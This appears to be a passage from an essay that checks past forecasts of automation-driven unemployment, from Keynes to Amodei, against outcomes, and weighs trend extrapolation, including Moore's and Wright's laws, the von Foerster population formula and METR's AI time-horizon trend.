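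In some industries, employment has grown despite automation. According to the economist James Bessen, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. Employment in farming fell instead, because people don't eat many times more when food gets cheaper. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts farmers and farm labourers at nearly half of American workers in 1870 and barely 1% today.

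But they have money left over for other things, and somebody has to make those. Some of the new spending goes on new kinds of products, and some of the new jobs consist of new kinds of tasks. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were doing kinds of work that had appeared since 1940.

This compensation isn't automatic. If the savings go to people who don't spend them, the economy can end up with the shortage of demand that worried Hansen and Summers. Displaced workers may also lack the right skills or live in the wrong place. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that new tasks added to the demand for American labour about as fast as automation reduced it between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast over the next thirty years.

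### If machines do the new tasks too

Skeptics usually reply to end-of-work forecasts that people have made them for two hundred years and mass unemployment has never followed. The theorists' best answer is that each past machine could do only a narrow range of tasks, so people always had the advantage in whatever new work came next. A machine that can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person would remove that advantage.

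In 1983 the Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors and lorries created many new tasks, such as repairing engines, but horses couldn't do them.

Some economists answer with comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, they will be more useful in some jobs than in others, and people can do the rest. This is true as long as machines are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1960, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Similarly, if a firm can rent as many machines as it likes for $3 per hour of human work replaced, it won't pay a person more than $3 an hour to do the same thing.

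So compensation would fail if machines could do nearly all tasks, new and old, for less than a living wage, and customers didn't much mind whether a person did the work. Past employment figures can't show whether this will happen, because these conditions have never all held at once.

There might not be much warning either, because employment could look healthy until quite late. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their whole day on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Demand for the product would have to grow tenfold to keep them all employed, which is at least possible. At 99%, they would be a hundred times as productive, and demand would have to grow a hundredfold. At 100%,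 no work would be left for people, however much customers bought.

A forecaster has to predict both what machines will be able to do by a given date and how employers and consumers will respond. Most of the forecasts below got at least one of these wrong.

### Keynes's two forecasts

Keynes based his forecast of a four- to eightfold rise in living standards largely on compound growth. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he noted that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a hundred years.

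That forecast has done very well. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2021) calculates that British income per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level, even though Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries. American output per person is now about seven times what it was in 1929.

Keynes based his prediction of a fifteen-hour week on a theory of what people want. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel because we want to be above others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought people would soon satisfy the absolute ones and turn to "non-economic purposes". He expected that they would then work mainly because they would be unhappy doing nothing.

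Friedman's figures allow this to be compared with cruder methods. They show that the working week of full-time American workers fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930.

| Method, as of 1930 | Working week a century later |
|---|---|
| Keynes's theory | 15 hours |
| Same fall in hours as in the previous century | 25 hours |
| Same percentage fall as in the previous century | 32 hours |
| No change | 47 hours |
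| Actual figure in 2012 | 38.5 hours |

Friedman describes Keynes's forecast as roughly consistent with the previous hundred years, but Keynes forecast a fall of 32 hours in the working week, much steeper than the earlier fall of 22. Extrapolating the percentage trend came closest to the actual outcome, and even a forecast of no change was much closer than Keynes's. The working week kept shrinking at almost the old rate until 1970, when it was just under 39 hours, and has barely changed since.

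The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday* collects figures for working hours similar to Keynes's from the 1920s and 1930s, including a sixteen-hour week from the technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy, and a two-hour day from the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz. Some of these people may only have meant to illustrate how much industry could produce.

#### Why people kept working

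Friedman argues that most people still work long hours because inequality kept them from getting the income that Keynes expected would let them work less. Output per person grew as Keynes expected, but the typical family's income didn't. American median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3% a year after that, and the slowdown began at about the time the working week stopped shrinking. At the average rate for 1947 to 2012, median income would reach about three and a half times its starting level in a century, just below Keynes's range.

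The timing fits well, but the explanation implies that people whose incomes did rise quickly should have cut their hours. Crafts finds the opposite in Britain. In the early twentieth century the best-educated men worked the least, but by 2014 they were doing slightly more paid work each day than men with little education.

New products are probably a larger part of the answer. British men's average working hours fell by about 26% between 1931 and 2011, while income per person rose fivefold. If people had been content with what they consumed in 1931, they could have cut their hours by 80%. Instead they wanted more income to buy cars, washing machines and foreign holidays.

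Work also became more pleasant. The Roots of Progress cites Robert Gordon's estimate that 47% of American jobs in 1910 were "disagreeable" ones in farming, manual labour or domestic service, compared with 3% in 2009. Friedman accepts that this matters but points out that the shift was well under way long before 1970, so it can't easily explain why hours stopped falling then.

Crafts offers the best defence of Keynes, arguing that Keynes looked only at the working years. A fifteen-hour week would have given a working man in Britain 52% more time each week for leisure and housework than he had in 1931, but by 2011 the gain was only 20%. However, men now live longer and spend more years in retirement. Over his adult life, a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours outside paid work, 58% more than a 20-year-old man in 1931 and, by Crafts's estimate, more than Keynes would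 have predicted.

This correction is useful, but it doesn't make the theory right. About 70% of the extra hours come in retirement, and three-quarters of the increase in retirement comes from men living longer. Some of the time goes on housework, which men do more of now that most married women have jobs. Leisure alone rose by 37% to 48%. None of this happened because people ran out of things to buy. Crafts thinks the need to save for a long retirement is one reason people still work long weeks.

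Keynes suggested that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual effort within his lifetime, but that didn't happen until decades after his death in 1946. He was otherwise about right on what machines would make possible. His big error was in predicting what people would do with it.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson about "cybernation", their word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. They believed it gave the economy "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone enough to live on, because they thought the economy could no longer rely on jobs to distribute income.

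This was a plausible belief at the time, because American unemployment had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958 and factories were visibly automating. But unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969, while employment rose by more than eight million. A tax cut and spending on the Vietnam war helped, which suggests that the earlier unemployment came mostly from weak demand.

A federal commission on automation came to that conclusion in 1966. Its members included the growth economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther. The commission accepted that technological change had sped up but saw no sharp break with the past and expected none in the next decade. It was right. Productivity growth slowed after 1973, and the high unemployment of 1975 followed an oil shock and a recession.

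The commission had an easier forecast to make than the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, because unemployment had already fallen to about 4% by the time the commission reported. Its forecast was also close to "no change". Still, it correctly identified why people were out of work, while the committee overestimated the machines and ignored the jobs that extra spending would create.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, overestimated how quickly machines would improve, but he was right not to expect mass unemployment. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they couldn't drive a car down an ordinary street or hold a simple conversation. Simon relied on comparative advantage to predict the economic effects, and thought automation would mostly raise real wages. American employment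 grew from 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985.

Simon deserves less credit for this than he seems to. He argued that full employment would survive machines that could do anything, but no such machines have arrived. His theory of how labour markets would respond is therefore untested, as is Mandel's claim that capitalism can't survive full automation.

### Leontief and Rifkin

Leontief put no date on his comparison with horses, but he and Faye Duchin built a model. They started from tables of what each American industry buys from the others, assumed that computers and robots would spread quickly, and calculated how much labour each industry would need. In their fast-automation scenario, the economy would need about 20 million fewer workers in 2000 than it would without further automation, a reduction of nearly 12%.

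The model compared two ways of producing the same collection of goods, so the 20 million figure was not a forecast of unemployment. It left out the possibility that cheaper production would lead people to buy more, or to buy things that didn't exist yet. American employment grew from about 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000, when a larger share of adults had jobs than ever before.

The model did better at forecasting the mix of occupations. It projected that clerical workers would fall from about 18% of all workers in 1978 to 11% in 2000, and that professionals would rise from about 16% to 20%. The actual figures for 2000 were roughly 14% and 19%, though changes in how statisticians classify jobs make the comparison loose. Leontief and Duchin seem to have understood quite well what office computers would do, but somewhat overestimated how quickly employers would get rid of typists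 and clerks.

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that software was bringing the world close to an economy with almost no workers, and that more than 90 million of America's 124 million jobs were potentially vulnerable. US unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000.

Rifkin gave no deadline for his main claim, but he repeated a forecast by an international metalworkers' federation that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce could make all the goods anyone needed. Those thirty years have passed, and manufacturing still employs roughly one in seven of the world's workers. Rifkin was right that manufacturing would stop being a source of new work in rich countries, though others had said so before him. American factories lost more than four million jobs between 1995 and 2025.

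His book contains both kinds of error. The software of the 1990s couldn't do most of the jobs he worried about, and he underestimated how much work people would find in services.

### Frey and Osborne

The most famous estimate in this literature dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". They asked machine-learning experts to judge whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those answers and used it to rate 702 occupations by how much each relied on dexterity, creativity and social skill, which they considered the hardest things to automate.

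Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would disappear, but newspapers mostly left out this distinction.

Melanie Arntz and two colleagues objected in 2016 that people with the same job title do different tasks, and that many of them do some tasks that are hard to automate. Using surveys of individual workers' tasks, they estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They took the experts' view of the technology as given, so the gap between 9% and 47% comes mainly from analyzing tasks by worker instead of by job title.

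Later researchers checked what happened to the jobs. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and found that employment grew by 6% in the occupations most at risk and by 18% in those least at risk. At those rates, occupations that started with 47% of all jobs would still have had 44% after seven years. Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022, found no general acceleration in job losses in occupations often described as threatened.

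So the ranking had some predictive value, but a forecaster who extended the decades-long trend of slow growth in routine jobs would have got much the same result. Most telemarketing jobs, rated at 99% risk, disappeared over the following decade. But the number of accountants, rated at 94%, grew by about a quarter, and the number of heavy-lorry drivers, rated at 79%, rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million.

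Frey and Osborne thought software developers and writers were safe, giving them a risk of about 4%. Both are now among the occupations where AI can do the most, because language models turned out to be much better at writing and programming than at driving lorries. Experts in 2013 were wrong about the order in which machines would learn tasks, which is a serious problem for forecasting which jobs will go first.

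### Employment in December 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). That is slightly lower than in the spring of 2025 and low compared with most years since 1964. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 86,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the previous two months.

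Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is 61.8%, down from over 67% in 2000.

If AI were pushing people out of the labour force, the unemployment rate wouldn't show it. But the decline in the labour force is too small to hide a catastrophe. The labour force is about 170 million people, and even if all of the missing million wanted jobs, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Retirement and a fall in immigration also explain much of the decline. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, 47,000 new jobs a month, the recent average, is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

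Economists disagree about whether the labour market is strong. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", because almost everyone who wants a job has one. But if employers were that short of workers, they would probably be bidding up pay, and Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Weak hiring and falling real wages could be early signs that AI is reducing demand for labour, but an ordinary slowdown would also produce them.

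Comparing occupations is a better test than looking at the total. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations where AI can do the most tasks, and by 0.85 points among workers in the fifth where it can do the fewest. Whatever weakened the labour market seems to have affected both groups about equally.

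Surveys of employers also show little effect so far. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. SIEPR also cites a finding that firms' employment grew 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, but that is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing firms are probably more likely to buy new software.

### Young workers

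The strongest evidence of harm concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After controlling for firm-wide changes, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations were unaffected.

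The gap has since grown. An update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts it at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing them, and is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work.

The 19% gap is larger than the share of jobs lost. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). So more than a third of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, some of which may reflect young people taking those jobs who would otherwise have become programmers.

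There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Two studies cited by SIEPR find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. The AI models of 2022 also weren't good enough to replace many people. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such factors, the fall became noticeable only in 2024, a more plausible date for an effect of AI.

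Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates generative AI, and that their payroll data show larger gaps than national surveys do. But the gap persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They reasoned that the summer of 2026 was the first when enough firms were using AI to noticeably affect graduates, and that most graduates look for their first job in summer. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with previous summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting graduates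 who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but didn't change the result.

Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher counts as a loss in the payroll study but isn't unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's sample excludes students, so it misses anyone who goes back to university. Earlier figures did show unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years before. The evidence so far suggests that AI is changing which jobs young people get, and perhaps how good those jobs are, more than whether they work.

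How much weight this deserves depends on when AI became good enough to replace people. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that before December 2025 AI couldn't do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right, most of the fall before then had other causes, but that is no reassurance about 2027, because economists have less than a year of relevant data.

### Amodei's warning

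In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was a little over 4% in May 2026, at the early end of that timeframe, which runs until May 2030.

Summaries have already changed the claim. SIEPR omits "entry-level" and reports it as half of white-collar jobs, which would be a far bigger loss. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reports it as "some" entry-level jobs. Counting five years from that article would also move the deadline to November 2031, so a scorer should use the 2025 wording and date.

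Amodei's account has changed too. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a change of tone that May, when Amodei made the argument about the remaining 10% of a job. In June he again suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. These positions are compatible if the 10% eventually disappears, but they imply different dates.

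His head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment over the next year. McCrory's main explanation is that AI's abilities remain uneven, and that no occupation has all of its tasks handled by Anthropic's model, Claude. But a firm that automates half of each worker's tasks can manage with half the workers unless demand grows, so this protects jobs less than it seems to.

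By September, Anthropic had published three scenarios for American jobs. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives a four-year timescale for those losses. A scenario without a probability may be useful for planning, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

The claim about entry-level jobs will come true only if those jobs decline much faster than they have so far. The best available stand-in for entry-level office workers, though an imperfect one, is young workers in the more exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. At that rate, it will be about 22% below its 2022 level in May 2030. To be 50% below, it would have to fall by nearly 14% a year from now on, more than four times as fast.

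A rise in American unemployment from 4% to 10% would mean about ten million more unemployed people. It could happen quickly, since the rate doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after the end of 2007. Unemployment has reached 10% in three separate episodes since 1948, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI might give another one about a 12% chance before the deadline. Amodei's "could" isn't a probability, but if a follower reads it as 50%, their log score will be ln(0.50/0.12) = 1.43 higher than the baseline forecaster's if it happens and 0.57 lower if it doesn't. If a recession with some other cause raised unemployment to 10%, Amodei would be right about the rate but wrong about the cause.

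Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. Both men build the technology, and their forecasts of what it could do have held up better than their forecasts of how employers would react. Only about 20% of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and most of those use it for one or two purposes. But adoption is rising fast, and job losses delayed by slow adoption could still come.

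### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Main error | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes: living standards up four to eightfold by 2030 | Hit | None | Growth of 1.5% a year also hits |
| Keynes: fifteen-hour week by about 2030 | Almost certain miss | Consumers | The trend in hours and "no change" both come closer |
| Keynes: a quarter of the effort in farming, mining and manufacturing within his lifetime | Partial, decades late | Machines | "No change" misses |
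| Triple Revolution (1964): ever less need for labour | Miss | Both | "No change" in unemployment comes closer |
| US commission (1966): no sharp break in technology within ten years | Hit | None | Hit |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any human work by 1985 | Miss | Machines | "No change" hits |
| Simon: no mass unemployment from automation | Hit, but without the machines he expected | None shown | Hit |
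| Leontief (1983): workers go the way of horses | Unscorable, no date | | |
| Leontief and Duchin: fewer clerks, more professionals by 2000 | Partial | Employers, on clerks | "No change" misses |
| Rifkin (1995): an economy with almost no workers | Unscorable as written; the thirty-year claim about factories is a miss | Both | "No change" comes closer |
| Frey and Osborne (2013): machines could do 47% of jobs in a decade or two | Not yet due; a miss so far if read as job losses | Machines, on which jobs come first | Slow growth in routine jobs does about as well |
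| Amodei (2025): half of entry-level office jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | Not due until May 2030; well off the pace | Employers, so far | "No change" is ahead |

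## The record of trend extrapolation

A forecaster with no theory would have matched Keynes on living standards, and beaten Roberts on slumps and the Federal Reserve on interest rates, by assuming that the latest figure or growth rate would continue. This comparison makes extrapolation look better than it is, because someone who picks the baseline afterwards tends to pick a series that did continue as before. A trend-based forecast also depends on the forecaster's choice of series, start date and curve, and it can fail as badly as one based on theory.

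### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and forecast that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M2 Max had 67 billion in 2023, an average of one doubling every 2.1 years.

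Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost changes by a steady percentage each year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

where μ is the yearly rate of change, negative if the technology is getting cheaper. By the estimates of Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, solar modules by 10% and American milk by 2%.

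Wright's law ties the fall to experience instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general,

cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is everything produced so far and B is the cost of the first unit. A w of 0.32 gives Wright's 20%.

Under Wright's law, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, while under Moore's law the cost falls over time however much it buys. But the two laws are hard to tell apart in practice. If total production doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling becomes a fall of about 11% a year, which looks just like Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their forecasts and found that when one law was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount,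 and that Wright's law did only slightly better.

### Forecasting the past

The fairest test of these laws is a hindcast, in which researchers make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then check the result. Béla Nagy and colleagues did this in 2013 for 62 technologies. According to their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law performed best, with Moore's close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew at a steady rate as forecasts extended further ahead, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

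Farmer and Lafond used much of the same data but a different model. Nagy's team had fitted a line through each series, which assumes that costs return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest cost and assumed that every shock is permanent. They tested their model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances and DNA sequencing. For each possible starting year, they calculated the average rate of change over the previous five years and projected it up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

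Leaving out some corrections, the typical squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is how much the yearly change bounces around, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because random shocks pile up. The second grows faster, because a mistake in the estimated rate repeats every year. With five years of data, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. Using sixteen years instead cuts the twenty-year error by at least a third.

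The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this, and it then fitted well. This is a bigger achievement than a good average forecast because it lets a forecaster estimate in advance how wrong a trend is likely to be.

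However, the test was easier than a real forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole history, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend in forecasts more than about eleven years ahead.

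Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the sample, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so forecasts of the fastest trends, which matter most for AI, should have the widest error ranges.

### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known success of trend extrapolation. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made with energy-economy models, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

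| Yearly fall | Cost after ten years, as a share of the 2010 cost |
|---|---|
| Average model projection, 2.6% | 77% |
| Highest model projections, just under 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend for solar modules, 10% | 35% |
| Actual, 15% | 20% |

The models were theory-driven. They calculated the cheapest mix of energy sources from assumptions about cost and demand, and many modellers had set a minimum price for solar power or a limit on how fast it could spread. Forecasts that extended the trend were also too pessimistic, but much less so.

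Farmer and Lafond published a forecast of solar module prices that runs to 2030. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Assuming prices fall about 10% a year, the central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 in 2013 dollars. They gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

For 2024, the same method gives a central forecast of $0.27 and a 95% range of roughly $0.06 to $1.28. Chinese modules sold that year for about $0.10, or $0.07 in 2013 dollars. A glut that left manufacturers losing money caused part of the drop, but the price was still within the range. The central forecast was almost four times the actual price in 2013 dollars.

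Experts have also sometimes been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Trends that broke

Moore's industry also produced one of the clearest failures of trend extrapolation. Clock speeds rose 38-fold in ten years, from 100 megahertz for a Pentium processor in 1994 to 3,800 for a Pentium 4 in 2004. Extrapolating that growth for another ten or twenty years must have seemed quite safe, since transistors were still shrinking on schedule. At the same rate, a processor would have run at about 144,000 megahertz in 2014 and about 5.5 million in 2024. The fastest desktop chips in 2024 reached about 6,000, so a forecast of no change from 2004 would have been far more accurate. Chips had become too hot to run much faster, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors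 on each chip.

#### The world population formula

The most spectacular failure came due three weeks ago. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on 13 November 2026, when the population becomes infinite.

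Von Foerster and his colleagues had a theory for why human populations grow faster as they get larger. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete for food, but people, they argued, can communicate and work together, so a larger population is better at overcoming nature. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people, the population follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives the simplest version, N = C/(t₀ − t), in which the population doubles each time the time left until t₀ halves. An exponential curve, by contrast, has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity.

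The formula fitted the 24 estimates with a typical deviation of about 7%, and the paper put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years. The paper also noted that it was extending the data by only 4%. That is the correct figure for the number of years, but it is misleading because, on the formula, the population had doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958 and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

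| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | about 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

For decades the forecast seemed to do well. Umpleby published a follow-up in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the break from the curve to around 2000.

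The failure was visible in the growth rate about twenty years before it appeared in the totals. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and by 1980 it was below what the formula required. The feedback had stopped working because people in richer countries were having fewer children, and growth has slowed much further since 1990. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November. Growth at the rate of the 1950s would have given about 10 billion, which is too high but a respectable forecast for 66 years ahead.

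#### World output

Andrey Korotayev and colleagues applied the same mathematics to world output and found that a hyperbola fitted estimates from the year 1 to 1973 very closely. They squared the denominator because, in their model, output per person grew along with population. On that curve, output became infinite on 23 July 2005.

The curve was fitted in hindsight, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows what a careful forecaster in 1973 might have concluded from two thousand years of data. It implied growth of 6% in 1973 and a higher rate each year after that, but world output has grown by about 3% a year since then.

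In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy built a version of the earlier growth curves that allows for random shocks, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Nobody expects infinite output, so the useful prediction is that growth should speed up sharply before then. That hasn't happened yet, and the failure of the earlier curves is a good reason to doubt the date. Their failure is weaker evidence against the feedback itself, because if AI can do research, more output could again pay for more researchers, even if people don't have more children.

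### American income per head

American income per head, in sharp contrast to these curves, has followed almost the same trend since 1870, growing by a little under 2% a year. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones fitted a straight line to the logarithm of income per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 was only about 5% off, even though the Depression and a world war came in between.

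The trend has also outlasted many theories. Hansen thought in 1938 that the conditions behind it had gone. The Triple Revolution committee thought in 1964 that machines had made productive capacity almost unlimited. Long-wave writers expected it to speed up and slow down every few decades, which it has done only slightly. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet produced no lasting acceleration, which is probably the best simple argument for expecting AI to be less disruptive than its developers think.

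Trend extrapolation wouldn't always have looked so impressive. In 1933, income per head was more than a quarter below its 1929 level, so a ten-year forecast scored that year would have missed badly. Growth has also been slower lately, averaging 1.2% since 2007, which has left income per head about 14% lower than 2% growth would have made it.

The United States is also a favourable choice of country for trend extrapolation. Japanese income per head grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973. Extending that trend to 2000 would have predicted an income eight times the 1973 level, but actual income less than doubled. Japan had been catching up with countries that already had better technology, and the trend line couldn't show when Japan would run out of technology to copy.

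No one knows quite why the American growth trend is so steady. The number of researchers has multiplied and education has spread, which should have raised growth if each researcher and each year of schooling had stayed as productive as before. Growth seems to have held steady because increasing effort has offset falling returns. This balance may not last, and AI could upset it by adding an enormous number of researchers.

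### METR's time horizon

The most influential trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. This measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work, since models are usually several times faster than people.

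In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR found that this figure had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs that it had recently been doubling about every four months. Extending the slower trend by twenty months, to November 2026, gives roughly 7 hours (2.9 doublings), and extending the faster one gives 32 hours (five doublings). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figure, up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

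The fast trend was clearly closer, but a forecaster who used the slow trend with Farmer and Lafond's error ranges would have done fairly well. Their rule for K gives about 0.9 for a series that doubles every seven months. With six years of data, the typical error after twenty months is then a factor of nearly four, which would have given a range of about 2 to 28 hours. Applying a rule about costs to this series is a stretch, but the result suggests that the slow forecast's narrow range was a bigger problem than its low central estimate.

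With that error range, a forecaster using the slow trend would have given a 28% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours, and one using the fast trend would have given 70%. The second forecaster's log score is higher by ln(0.70/0.28) = 0.92, which is a real gain, though it comes from a single result.

#### Choosing the start date

The fast trend's success doesn't mean that recent data is always better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours and gave three doubling times. That model came out in November 2025, so each rate gives a forecast for a year later:

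| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

Using the most recent data was the best choice in March 2025 but seems to have been the worst ten months later. A forecaster would have needed information from outside the series to know which start date to use.

People did try to find such reasons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that training on easily checked programming tasks might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The best models then managed about two hours, and he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no sudden jump. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training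 took up a large share of computing budgets. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the slowdown hasn't appeared so far.

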